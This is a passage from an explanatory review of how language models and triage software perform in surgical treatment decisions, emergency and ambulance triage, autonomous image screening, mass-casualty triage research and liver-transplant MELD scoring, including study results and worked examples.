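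*ChatGPT in precision medicine*, a review, describes a comparison of ChatGPT's recommendations with specialist teams' decisions for 128 patients with narrowed heart arteries. One version of ChatGPT recommended bypass surgery for 82% of the patients whom the teams had chosen for it, but recommended widening the artery from inside for only 43.7% of those chosen for that treatment. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.17 and 0.03 for the two versions tested.

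Kappa can also understate a model's performance. It tends to fall when one choice is much more common than the others, even if the model makes few mistakes. In *The Performance of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in Interpreting Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound*, both models agreed with clinicians on about 81% of management decisions, with kappas of about 0.61, and the researchers argue that the gap between the two figures does not imply poor performance. It also helps to report the agreement a program would get by always giving the most common answer.

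### Tests of more recent models

*Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on 67 patients from an Australian hospital. Each patient had at least one unruptured aneurysm, a bulge in a brain artery that might bleed. Doctors can seal an aneurysm, through the blood vessels or by opening the skull, or they can observe it with repeat scans. The hospital's team had chosen to observe 49 of the patients, so a program that always answered "observe" would have agreed with the team on 49. ChatGPT agreed with the team on 50 patients, Gemini on 49 and Claude on 48.

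The models did better than that comparison suggests, because they identified some of the patients the team wanted to treat. But they lost that advantage by also recommending treatment for others the team preferred to watch.

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) is a Korean study of cancers of the bile ducts, gallbladder and pancreas. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the researchers gave 107 cases to GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four were worse at identifying patients for surgery than patients for chemotherapy. Part of the mismatch between the models and the multidisciplinary board comes from the scoring, which counted only the first treatment. If the board wanted to operate at once and a model suggested chemotherapy followed by surgery, the study counted this as a disagreement,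 even though both expected an operation.

Hospitals may be unwilling to send patient records to an outside company, so *Not Whether to Operate but How Far?* (Yanagita, Saito and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. The preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, covers 109 patients with bowel cancer at two hospitals. All of them were going to have surgery, and the question was whether to do the operation the guideline recommends or change its extent. The surgeons' conference had changed it for 44 patients.

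| | Agreement with the surgeons or board | Agreement from always giving the most common answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayan and colleagues, treat or observe | 71.6% to 74.6% | 73.1% | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| Jo and colleagues, type of treatment (first answers) | 48.6% to 72.9% | 72.0% | 0.12 to 0.43 |
| Yanagita and colleagues, extent of surgery | 64.2% to 76.1% | 59.6% | 0.24 to 0.50 |

Even in the best condition, the open models judged about a quarter of the bowel cancer patients differently from the conference. For the 44 patients whose operation the conference had changed, the models named the right kind of change in only 13.6% to 31.8% of cases. Yanagita and colleagues also tried a prompt that set out the surgeons' reasoning in steps. This prompt raised agreement for the three weakest models and lowered it for the two strongest. Letting a model reason at length before answering did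 not help in the two models where the researchers could control this.

The best surgical results among the recent tests come from breast cancer. *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* (Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the cases of 86 patients at a Romanian centre. The model agreed with the specialists on 87.2% of choices between removing the whole breast and removing part of it, and on 93.0% of choices about surgery in the armpit, where the kappa was 0.86. Agreement on whether to reconstruct the breast was lower, at 80.2%. The model matched the reference answers for hormone treatment, radiotherapy and targeted drugs every time, but the researchers had based those answers on guidelines that their prompt also told the model to follow. Because every patient in the study had surgery, it can't show whether GPT-5.5 would recognise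 someone who should not have an operation.

### Different answers to the same question

A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different recommendations. Yanagita and colleagues ran one of their models, GPT-OSS, twice with identical settings, and its answer changed for 20 of the 109 patients.

Jo and colleagues asked every question four times, each time in a new chat. Gemini 3 Pro was the most stable, with later answers differing from the first in 12.8% of cases on average, compared with 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o. This variation makes it hard to say which model is best. By first answers, which are all a doctor who asks only once would see, GPT-4o came top with 72.9% agreement and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came last with 48.6%. By each model's most frequent answer, leaving out ties, Gemini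 3 Pro came top with 74.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to 66.3%.

A hospital could ask a model about each case several times and refer any case with mixed answers to a person. That would catch unstable recommendations but miss those that are wrong every time. In the aneurysm study, each model gave the same answer all five times for more than 80% of patients, yet none did clearly better than always choosing observation.

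The advice also depends on the model. ChatGPT and Gemini agreed on 92.5% of the aneurysm patients, and both recommended treatment significantly more often than the hospital's team. Claude was more cautious, advising observation in seven cases where the other two advised treatment. Which chatbot a patient consults before seeing a specialist may therefore affect whether they arrive expecting a procedure.

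A doctor also can't tell good advice from bad by the quality of the explanation. Jo and colleagues report that the models' reasons were fluent and sounded clinical whether or not the recommendation matched the board's. They advise checking each stated fact against the original reports.

### What agreement with surgeons can prove

Suppose surgeons make the better choice for 80 of 100 hypothetical patients. A model that made the better choice every time would agree with the surgeons on only 80 patients, so it would score lower on agreement than a model that copied all 100 of their decisions, mistakes included.

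Surgeons also disagree with each other, as their widely varying operation rates suggest, so a model's score depends on whose decisions researchers compare it with. *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy*, a pilot study from July 2026, asked two surgeons and a model which operations might improve a child's walking. The surgeons agreed with each other on 79.2% of choices, while the model agreed with one surgeon on 83.9% and with the other on 73.4%. One surgeon apparently agreed more often with the model than with the other surgeon, though the figures are rough because the study had only eight patients.

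Agreement among surgeons can be much lower than that. *Assessing GPT-4o in cataract surgery decision-making* examined difficult choices of artificial lens and reported a kappa of 0.194 among the surgeons. GPT-4o's agreement with them was lower still, at 0.038 to 0.096, but this is weak evidence that its choices were bad, because the surgeons barely agreed with each other.

Narayan and colleagues re-examined the ten cases in which all three models recommended treatment but the team chose observation. In every case the team knew something that the models' summary left out. One man had suffered a stroke during his last aneurysm procedure and had serious heart disease. One woman had progressive dementia. Some of the other patients had aneurysms that had been stable for years, and some kept missing appointments. A published scoring system did not clearly favour observation for any of the ten,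 so the models' advice was defensible on the facts they received. The researchers already knew what the team had decided when they looked for these explanations, and might have found equally good reasons for the opposite choice.

*Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, from July 2026, reports outcomes for patients with bile duct cancer who had surgery although ChatGPT had recommended something else. In half of them, surgeons removed the whole tumour without serious complications. This supports the board's decision for those patients, because ChatGPT's advice would probably have led to drug treatment aimed at slowing the disease rather than curing it. The results for the other half are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how those patients would have done without surgery, and the study did not compare survival.

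### Scoring against a guideline or an outcome

Researchers can score a model against a guideline instead of surgeons' decisions. *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* (2026) did this for inflamed gallbladders and related conditions. The "neuro-symbolic" system combines language models with explicit rules. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2 each read the case and propose an answer with a confidence score. The system also extracts findings such as the white blood cell count and applies rules from the Tokyo Guidelines, an international standard published in 2018. One rule classifies the inflammation as at least moderate if symptoms have lasted more than 72 hours. When the two answers differ, the system weighs the models' confidence scores and checks each answer against the rules.

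The system answered 29 of 30 multiple-choice questions correctly, while ten general surgeons averaged 82.3%. All the patients were invented, and only ten of the questions were about treatment. More importantly, the experts who wrote the answer key used the same guidelines that the developers had built into the system. The result shows that the system applies those guidelines more consistently than people do from memory, which could be useful, but not that following them is best for each patient. If the woman with the weak heart had moderate inflammation and counted as high-risk, the guidelines would call for draining the gallbladder and removing it later, and the plan she and her surgeon agreed on would be marked wrong, whatever her reasons for preferring it.

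Another way to grade a decision is by what happened to the patient. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Surgeon Decision-Making for Operative Intervention in Small Bowel Obstruction* (2026), a conference abstract from May, compared ChatGPT 4.0 with surgeons at a Michigan hospital. The researchers selected 50 patients who had surgery for a blocked bowel and 50 who did not, all with worrying signs on their CT scans. Operating counted as correct if the surgeon found a problem, and waiting counted as correct if the patient did not later need surgery.

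ChatGPT chose surgery for 77.8% of patients, while the surgeons chose it for 50.5%. It recommended an unnecessary operation in 23.2% of cases, compared with 3.0% for the surgeons. But it wrongly advised waiting in only about 3% of cases, compared with 10.1% for the surgeons. Per 100 patients, following ChatGPT would have meant about 20 more unnecessary operations and seven fewer missed ones. That trade-off is worthwhile only if missing an operation does almost three times as much harm as operating unnecessarily. When a bowel strangulates, the harm could easily be that great. But in this study a missed operation meant the patient had surgery later, and the abstract does not report how much harm the delay did.

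The comparison was also unequal. The surgeons could examine their patients and watch them for hours, while ChatGPT received only the radiologist's written conclusions.

### The work behind a tidy summary

Most of the other studies give the model more information than that, but people still have to collect it and choose what to include before the model receives it. For the woman in the emergency department, a summary might read "gallstones, thickened gallbladder wall, weak heart". Before anyone could write that, a doctor had to examine her, decide that an ultrasound scan was the right test and find out about her heart. Whoever wrote the summary then had to judge which of the many findings mattered.

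*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models under more realistic conditions. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, the study tested the leading models of the time on 2,400 real cases in a simulated clinical setting. The models made important errors in diagnosis, in following guidelines and in interpreting laboratory results. Their performance also depended on the order in which they received the information, although that order should not change a diagnosis. Those models are now out of date, so the error rates may be too, but the study showed why a test should include gathering information.

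*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a newer, interactive evaluation. The model starts with some background on a patient with abdominal pain and can request one test at a time, such as a physical examination, an ultrasound scan or a liver blood test. After each result, it either requests another test or gives a diagnosis. This is closer to an emergency doctor's work, but the model has to choose from appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis and pancreatitis, so it can't conclude that the patient has something else or nothing serious. The evaluation also ends with the diagnosis, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to operate.

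Some relevant facts may never reach the record. BJS Academy's *Large-language models already match 80 percent of MDT decisions* summarises an older test of ChatGPT-4 on 100 bowel cancer cases from 2023. The model's answers fully matched the tumour board's for 82.8% of decisions made after the first treatment, which fits the figure in the title. The match was 72.5% before treatment, when the board was deciding whether and how to operate. Nearly all the mismatches involved frail, elderly patients, and the researchers call frailty and patients' wishes the model's "blind spots". They suggest that better notes on what patients want would help.

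### Showing the answers to a working tumour board

Very few studies have shown a language model's advice to doctors deciding on a real patient's treatment. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) did so for 17 patients at a German hospital. It used two small open models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, which ran on an ordinary laptop. The tumor board discussed each patient and reached a decision as usual before it received the models' recommendations, because the ethics committee did not want them to steer the decision. The board could then change its plan only if a model had raised something the doctors had overlooked or misjudged.

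The models put the board's preferred treatment first in 35% and 41% of cases. For seven patients, gpt-oss-20b gave no clear recommendation and suggested more tests. Board members judged the advice potentially dangerous in 27% of their ratings for gemma-3-12b and 17% for gpt-oss-20b. In one kind of error, a model treated a diagnostic tonsil removal as an operation meant to cure the cancer. Larger models might avoid such mistakes, but many hospitals could not run them on their own equipment.

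The board changed one of its 17 recommendations after gemma-3-12b flagged an unrelated CT finding that nobody had followed up. The doctors added a further examination to the plan.

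## Automated triage in emergency care and imaging

Unlike a tumour board, which already has a patient's scans and test results, a triage nurse usually has to judge without any tests how long a new arrival can safely wait. Software now helps with this judgement, and for a few narrow screening tasks it decides alone which patients need no further attention.

### Five levels of urgency

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which sorts patients from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) lists four questions for the nurse to answer in order.

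1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need? Someone who needs none is level 5, someone who needs one is level 4, and anyone who needs more is level 3.
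4. Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse consider a more urgent level.

The woman with pain under her right ribs is awake and stable, and her pain is bad but not severe. She will probably need blood tests and an ultrasound scan. The blood tests count as one resource, however many there are, and the scan counts as another, so she is level 3. If her pulse is 108, the nurse must reconsider and may move her to level 2.

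The handbook tells nurses to rate the patient's risk and ignore how busy the department is. When beds are short, colleagues may press nurses to downgrade patients, which the handbook calls dangerous and not uncommon.

Nurses often assign the wrong level on this scale. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, compared the levels assigned in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California with the care the patients went on to need. Nurses rated patients as less urgent than they were (under-triage) in 3.3% of visits and as more urgent than they were (over-triage) in 28.9%. Only 65.9% of the patients who needed critical treatment had been placed in level 1 or 2. Some stroke patients who needed a clot-dissolving drug had been placed in level 4. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk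 of under-triage than White patients.

These figures somewhat overstate the nurses' errors, because they are based on hindsight. A patient who was stable on arrival and collapsed three hours later counts as under-triaged. Sax and colleagues classed only about a third of the under-triage as meaningful, and the hospitals were using an earlier version of the index. Even so, software could make many errors and still improve on the nurses' ratings.

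### How software assigns a level

A triage program starts with what staff know in the first few minutes, such as age, vital signs, the main complaint and previous illnesses. It uses the records of past patients to estimate the probability of a bad outcome, then uses cut-offs to convert that probability into a triage level. For example, a hospital might put everyone with more than a 15% chance of needing intensive care in level 2 (an illustrative figure).

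Developers must choose what the program predicts. If they train it on the triage levels that nurses assigned, it will learn the nurses' errors, including any tendency to rate Black patients as less urgent. Later events, such as admission to intensive care, are less subjective, but prompt treatment can prevent them, just as early surgery can prevent a burst appendix.

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, describe a model that helps Swedish ambulance dispatchers decide which of several waiting callers should get the next ambulance. The model uses 2,367 pieces of information, of which 1,432 record whether a particular word or two-word phrase appears in the nurse's notes. Most of the others are answers to the standard questions that nurses ask callers. The model combines many small decision trees, each correcting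 some of the errors of the trees before it.

The program estimates four probabilities for each caller and gives them different weights:

- an abnormal first examination by the ambulance crew (weight 4)
- a journey to hospital with lights and sirens (weight 2)
- treatment by the crew, such as a drug or oxygen (weight 1)
- admission to hospital within 72 hours or death within 30 days (weight 1)

Suppose that the first caller's probabilities are 20%, 10%, 40% and 50%, and the second caller's are 10%, 5%, 60% and 80% (illustrative figures). The weighted scores are

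first caller: 4 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 1.9

second caller: 4 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.9

The program ranks the two callers equally, although the first is more likely to be unstable now and the second is more likely to be admitted to hospital. With a weight of 3 on the first item, the second caller would get the ambulance. Spangler and colleagues chose the weights so that the score would behave like the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a widely used scale based on vital signs. That is reasonable, but any set of weights makes some kinds of danger count for more than others.

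### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that a triage method rates as urgent, and specificity is the share of other patients that it rates as not urgent. A hospital can raise a program's sensitivity by lowering the cut-off for an urgent rating, but this lowers its specificity.

In an illustrative emergency department, 50 of every 1,000 arrivals are emergencies. The table shows what happens at two cut-offs.

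| | Emergencies missed | Other patients rated urgent | Share of urgent ratings that are emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 70% specificity | 2.5 | 285 | 14% |
| 99% sensitivity, 50% specificity | 0.5 | 475 | 9% |

At the lower cut-off, the program misses about one emergency in every two thousand arrivals, down from two or three in every thousand. It over-triages 95 more people for each extra emergency it catches. The change is worthwhile if missing an emergency does at least 95 times as much harm as rating somebody urgent unnecessarily.

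Under-triage mostly harms the patient who waits too long. An over-triaged patient may be seen sooner, perhaps with some unnecessary tests, and the harm is mainly to everyone else who is waiting, including patients with real emergencies, who now share the urgent queue with 475 other people instead of 285. This harm also depends on how busy the department is. An unnecessary urgent rating does very little harm at four in the morning, when beds are empty, but on a crowded Monday evening, a program that rates more than half of all arrivals as urgent hardly helps staff choose whom to see first.

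The AUC, which most triage studies report, summarises performance across all cut-offs, so it doesn't show how many patients a hospital would miss at the cut-off it uses. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and other digital triage. In four studies of adults in emergency departments, the pooled AUC for predicting critical illness or deterioration was 0.874. Where studies compared a model directly with conventional triage, the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.12 higher.

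Ashour and colleagues also projected that, per 10,000 visits, such a model would miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Three or four false alarms for each extra case caught would be an excellent trade-off, but the projections depend on assumed cut-offs and rates of illness. They conclude in their review that nobody has yet shown that such models improve patients' outcomes or are ready for routine use.

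### Moving patients up a queue

The effect of an error also depends on what happens after the software's assessment. In the most cautious design, the software reorders a queue and a person still examines every case in full. Hospitals use this design for scans, where a program checks each new image for signs of a problem such as bleeding in the brain and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's list. The stroke alerts described earlier similarly bring a suspected blockage to doctors' attention sooner.

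This counts as a fairly high degree of delegation, because the program reorders the scans without anyone's approval. The stakes are lower than that suggests, since a radiologist eventually reads every scan. But a patient whose scan the program misses can be worse off than without the software. Suppose a radiologist reads ten scans an hour, and a scan with a small bleed is tenth in the queue. The radiologist would normally finish it within an hour. If the program misses the bleed and moves seven later scans ahead of it, the patient waits another 42 minutes. On a busy night, the program could keep moving new scans ahead, making the delay much longer. A hospital can limit the delay by setting a maximum wait, after which a scan goes to the top of the queue however the program classified it.

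### Giving advice to dispatchers and nurses

In another design, the software recommends a triage level or an order of priority, and a member of staff decides whether to follow it. Spangler and colleagues tested a Swedish dispatch program of this kind in a randomised trial. The trial concerned ambulances rather than emergency departments, but it is relevant here because the judgement is similar and randomised evidence on automated triage is scarce.

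The trial ran at two dispatch centres from 2021 to 2024. It covered situations in which an ambulance became available while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. In half of these, chosen at random, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest risk score. In the others, the computer calculated the scores but did not display them. The dispatcher then spoke to the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance. The crews later measured the patients' vital signs, which let the researchers check whether the first ambulance had gone to the patient with the worst NEWS.

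It had done so in 68.3% of the 1,245 situations with the software and 62.5% without it, counting ties as correct. Choosing at random would have scored 55.7%. Dispatchers without the software therefore did only a little better than chance, mostly because low-priority patients are hard to compare over the telephone. The software roughly doubled their advantage over chance. It may also have saved time. The typical delay between comparing the patients and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the software and 202 without it, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

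The result is fragile because the p-value was 0.047, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could make the difference non-significant. They stopped the trial short of the planned 1,500 situations because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the comparison when the computer assigned them to work without the scores. The main outcome was a vital-signs score, so better choices of patient didn't necessarily speed recovery or prevent deaths.

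Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score 80.9% of the time when they could see the scores and 54.0% when they could not. If they had always followed the software, an estimated 72.2% of choices would have been correct, so by this measure their overrides made the results slightly worse. The screen also showed whether the model's confidence in its choice was high or low. The model was right 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both cases. Some of the overrides may still have been sensible, because a nurse who has spoken to a caller can notice things that a vital-signs score does not measure.

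Spangler and colleagues mention an earlier randomised trial of software designed to detect cardiac arrests during emergency calls. The software had no effect on how well dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests, which the trial's investigators blamed on dispatchers failing to act on the alerts. The main practical argument for letting software act without waiting for approval is that a recommendation can't help a patient if staff ignore it, but this only applies when the software is better than the people who would overrule it.

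### Language models rating urgency

Language models can rate urgency from an ordinary description, without the fixed questions and codes that older triage programs require. Results vary widely across models and tests.

In *Evaluation of Online Large Language Models as Decision Support* (Henn, Feodorovici and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, eight specialist surgeons and 14 final-year medical students judged which of 100 real cases of abdominal pain from the University Hospital in Bonn were urgent. The researchers counted as urgent the 51 patients who had needed surgery within 24 hours.

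| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 47% |
| Specialist surgeons | 86% | 64% |
| Medical students | 80% | 44% |

These are median scores. On these 100 cases, GPT-4o would have missed none of the urgent patients and the surgeons about seven, but GPT-4o would have raised about five more false alarms. Its result looks clearly better partly because half the patients in the test needed an urgent operation. In the illustrative department where 50 of 1,000 arrivals are emergencies, the same percentages would mean seven fewer missed emergencies and about 105 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra emergency caught. Many hospitals would accept that, but they would be less happy with a model that recommended admission for nearly everyone with abdominal pain. It would rarely send home anyone who needed a bed, but staff would still have to do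 all the sorting.

Both models are now old, and the specialists, like the surgeons in earlier comparisons, worked only from written cases.

In children's emergency care, the choice of model can matter more than whether a model or a nurse rates urgency. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared the urgency levels assigned by nurses and chatbots with those assigned by physicians. Nurses matched the physicians for 53.1% of patients. ChatGPT 4o matched them more often, at 76.1%, and Grok 3 less often, at 47.0%.

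Patients also use chatbots at home, with no nurse involved. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested it. The group's statement, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), cites OpenAI's figure of about 40 million daily users within weeks of the launch.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the chatbot on 60 case descriptions they had written, each presented in 16 variations that changed details such as the patient's race, sex and insurance. The chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (52%), it under-triaged the patient,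 advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department.

That figure attracted most of the attention, but it comes from only two medical scenarios. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot recommended the emergency department every time. The test therefore shows a serious weakness with at least one condition that can worsen quickly while the patient still seems fairly well, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. In its explanation of the asthma case, the chatbot noted a rising level of carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

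Details that should not have mattered sometimes changed the response. In one case of a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results. In borderline cases, a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of recommendations that changed from 3.3% to 13.3%, although nearly all the changed recommendations stayed within what doctors considered acceptable.

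Newer general-purpose models have done better with breathing problems in a different test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 8% of 50 high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. The cases and scoring differed, so the gap between 8% and the asthma results does not measure progress. An 8% error rate in high-risk cases would still be high for a tool with millions of users.

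A consumer chatbot formally only gives information, which is the lowest degree of delegation. But if it advises someone to stay at home and they do, no clinician learns of the case, and the effect on that patient is the same as if a machine had been authorized to turn them away.

### Clearing patients without human review

Regulators have authorised some systems to make screening decisions without a clinician interpreting the image. The best established is IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient returns for another screening in 12 months.

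The FDA authorised the software only for adults of 22 and over who had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It excluded patients who already had symptoms such as persistent loss of vision, and pregnant patients, in whom the disease can progress very quickly. In the trial behind the authorisation, which enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, sensitivity was about 87% and specificity about 90%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 people screened had the disease (an illustrative figure), the software would miss about 13 of them and refer about 90 others unnecessarily.

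Missing 13 patients in every 100 is more tolerable in screening for diabetic retinopathy than in deciding whether to send people with chest pain home from an emergency department. Retinopathy usually takes years to threaten sight, so the next year's screening has a good chance of catching cases missed this year. Many people with diabetes also skip their eye examinations, and for them the alternative to the software is often no screening.

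Normal chest X-rays are another candidate for automation. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report them without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it classifies an image as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal images and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%. Because it was so cautious, it removed less than a tenth of the radiologists' work. It would save more work in a clinic where most X-rays were normal.

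Some British hospitals check for skin cancer with DERM, software from Skin Analytics that assesses close-up photographs of moles and other marks. It can take patients with harmless marks off the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the picture. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, recommended that hospitals use it for three years while they collect more evidence. There is limited evidence on how well it works on black and brown skin, because the studies included few patients with those skin colours.

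These tasks are unusually easy to delegate. Each involves a narrow question about one kind of image, so developers can test the software on the same sort of case it will be used for. An expert can check the answer afterwards by looking at the same image or taking a skin sample. Patients with an unclear photograph or a doubtful result are sent to a person, which is a safe fallback.

Emergency triage has few of these advantages. The woman with pain under her ribs could have gallstones, a heart attack, pneumonia or something nobody has considered yet. Her condition may change within the hour, and a specialist reviewing the nurse's notes the next day would not see what the nurse saw. A machine can still send doubtful cases to a person, but in a crowded department most cases are doubtful to some extent.

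Even when the task is narrow, somebody has to check the patients the software clears, because its misses are hard to notice otherwise. A hospital could have radiologists reread a random sample of the X-rays it clears. If one in a thousand of these were cleared by mistake, the radiologists would need to reread about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is a lot of work, though probably much less than rereading them all.

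### Mass casualties and In the Moment

Emergency departments generally treat the sickest patients first and expect to reach everyone else in time. After an explosion or a battle, there may be far more casualties than the medical staff can treat, and treating the sickest first may then lead to more deaths.

In a hypothetical case, a medic can treat only one of two casualties. The first has a 90% chance of dying without treatment and an 80% chance with it. The second has a 50% chance of dying without treatment and a 10% chance with it. A program that ranked them by risk would choose the first, but treating the second would do more good because it would reduce the chance of death by 40 percentage points instead of 10. Mass-casualty triage therefore needs estimates of how much treatment would help each casualty, but there are hardly any records of comparable untreated casualties.

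Even with perfect estimates, some medics would give the last unit of blood to whoever is most likely to survive, and others would give it to whoever is worst hurt. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a programme called In the Moment for such "difficult decisions where experts often disagree" (DARPA, 2025).

The programme's approach is to match an algorithm to particular human decision-makers. According to DARPA (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology were to identify and measure the attributes that shape how people decide in such situations, while Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research were to build algorithms that showed the same attributes as trusted humans. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes a numerical alignment score based on those attributes, which is meant to help people decide how far to trust an algorithm. Trust here means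 a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision.

Scoring an algorithm by its similarity to a chosen medic has some appeal. If experts disagree about the right choice, nobody can calculate an error rate, but developers can still measure similarity. This approach could also make the values in the software explicit. A commander who knew that an algorithm strongly favoured the casualties most likely to survive could decide whether that was acceptable before anyone was hurt.

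But somebody still has to choose which medic the algorithm should resemble. That choice settles the ethical question the experts disagreed about, and the casualties have no say in it. A medic's willingness to delegate is also a doubtful measure of whether delegating is wise. She might hand decisions to a system that matched her priorities without knowing that it often misclassified internal bleeding as a minor injury. An alignment score would have to be used alongside ordinary tests of medical accuracy.

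Published results are limited. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that its algorithms, which use language models, matched human decision-makers on several attributes and outperformed baseline models in the programme's first phase. Kitware is a contractor describing its own work, and matching a medic's choices does not show that more casualties would survive. DARPA originally planned to move from triage in small military units to mass-casualty events in the second phase, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a second phase that extends the work to cybersecurity.

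## Ranking patients for transplants, waiting lists and insurance approval

Donor livers are scarce, but a transplant service knows its patients in advance and can rank them before a liver becomes available, whereas a medic with two casualties and one unit of blood has minutes to choose. Many countries use a formula to do this ranking. Health services and insurers also use scores and software to help decide who has other operations and how soon.

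### One patient's place in the queue for a liver

The United States ranks liver patients aged 12 and over by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD. The score reflects how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant, and a higher score means a higher place in the queue. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, or OPTN, makes the country's rules for sharing organs and publishes the formula. The current version, MELD 3.0, took effect in July 2023, according to HRSA's *Updates to Medical Urgency Scoring of Liver Transplant Candidates in Effect*. (HRSA is the federal agency that oversees the network.) For an adult, the formula is

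MELD = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine)

In the formula, ln is the natural logarithm, so if the other results stay the same, each doubling of bilirubin adds the same number of points. Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood. INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Low sodium and low levels of albumin, a protein the liver makes, are signs of advanced disease. The formula also limits extreme results, for example by treating any creatinine above 3.0 as 3.0, and any bilirubin, INR or creatinine below 1.0 as 1.0.

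The table works out the score for a hypothetical 52-year-old woman with a badly scarred liver.

| | Her result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 6.00 |
| Sex | Female | 1.33 |
| Bilirubin | 4.0 mg/dL | 6.32 |
| Sodium | 131 mmol/L | 4.92 |
| Bilirubin and sodium together | | −2.00 |
| INR | 1.8 | 5.34 |
| Creatinine | 1.4 mg/dL | 3.75 |
| Albumin | 2.8 g/dL | 1.30 |
| Albumin and creatinine together | | −0.43 |
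| Total | | 26.53 |

The total rounds to 27, on a scale from 6 to 40. A man with the same blood results would score 25.20, which rounds to 25.

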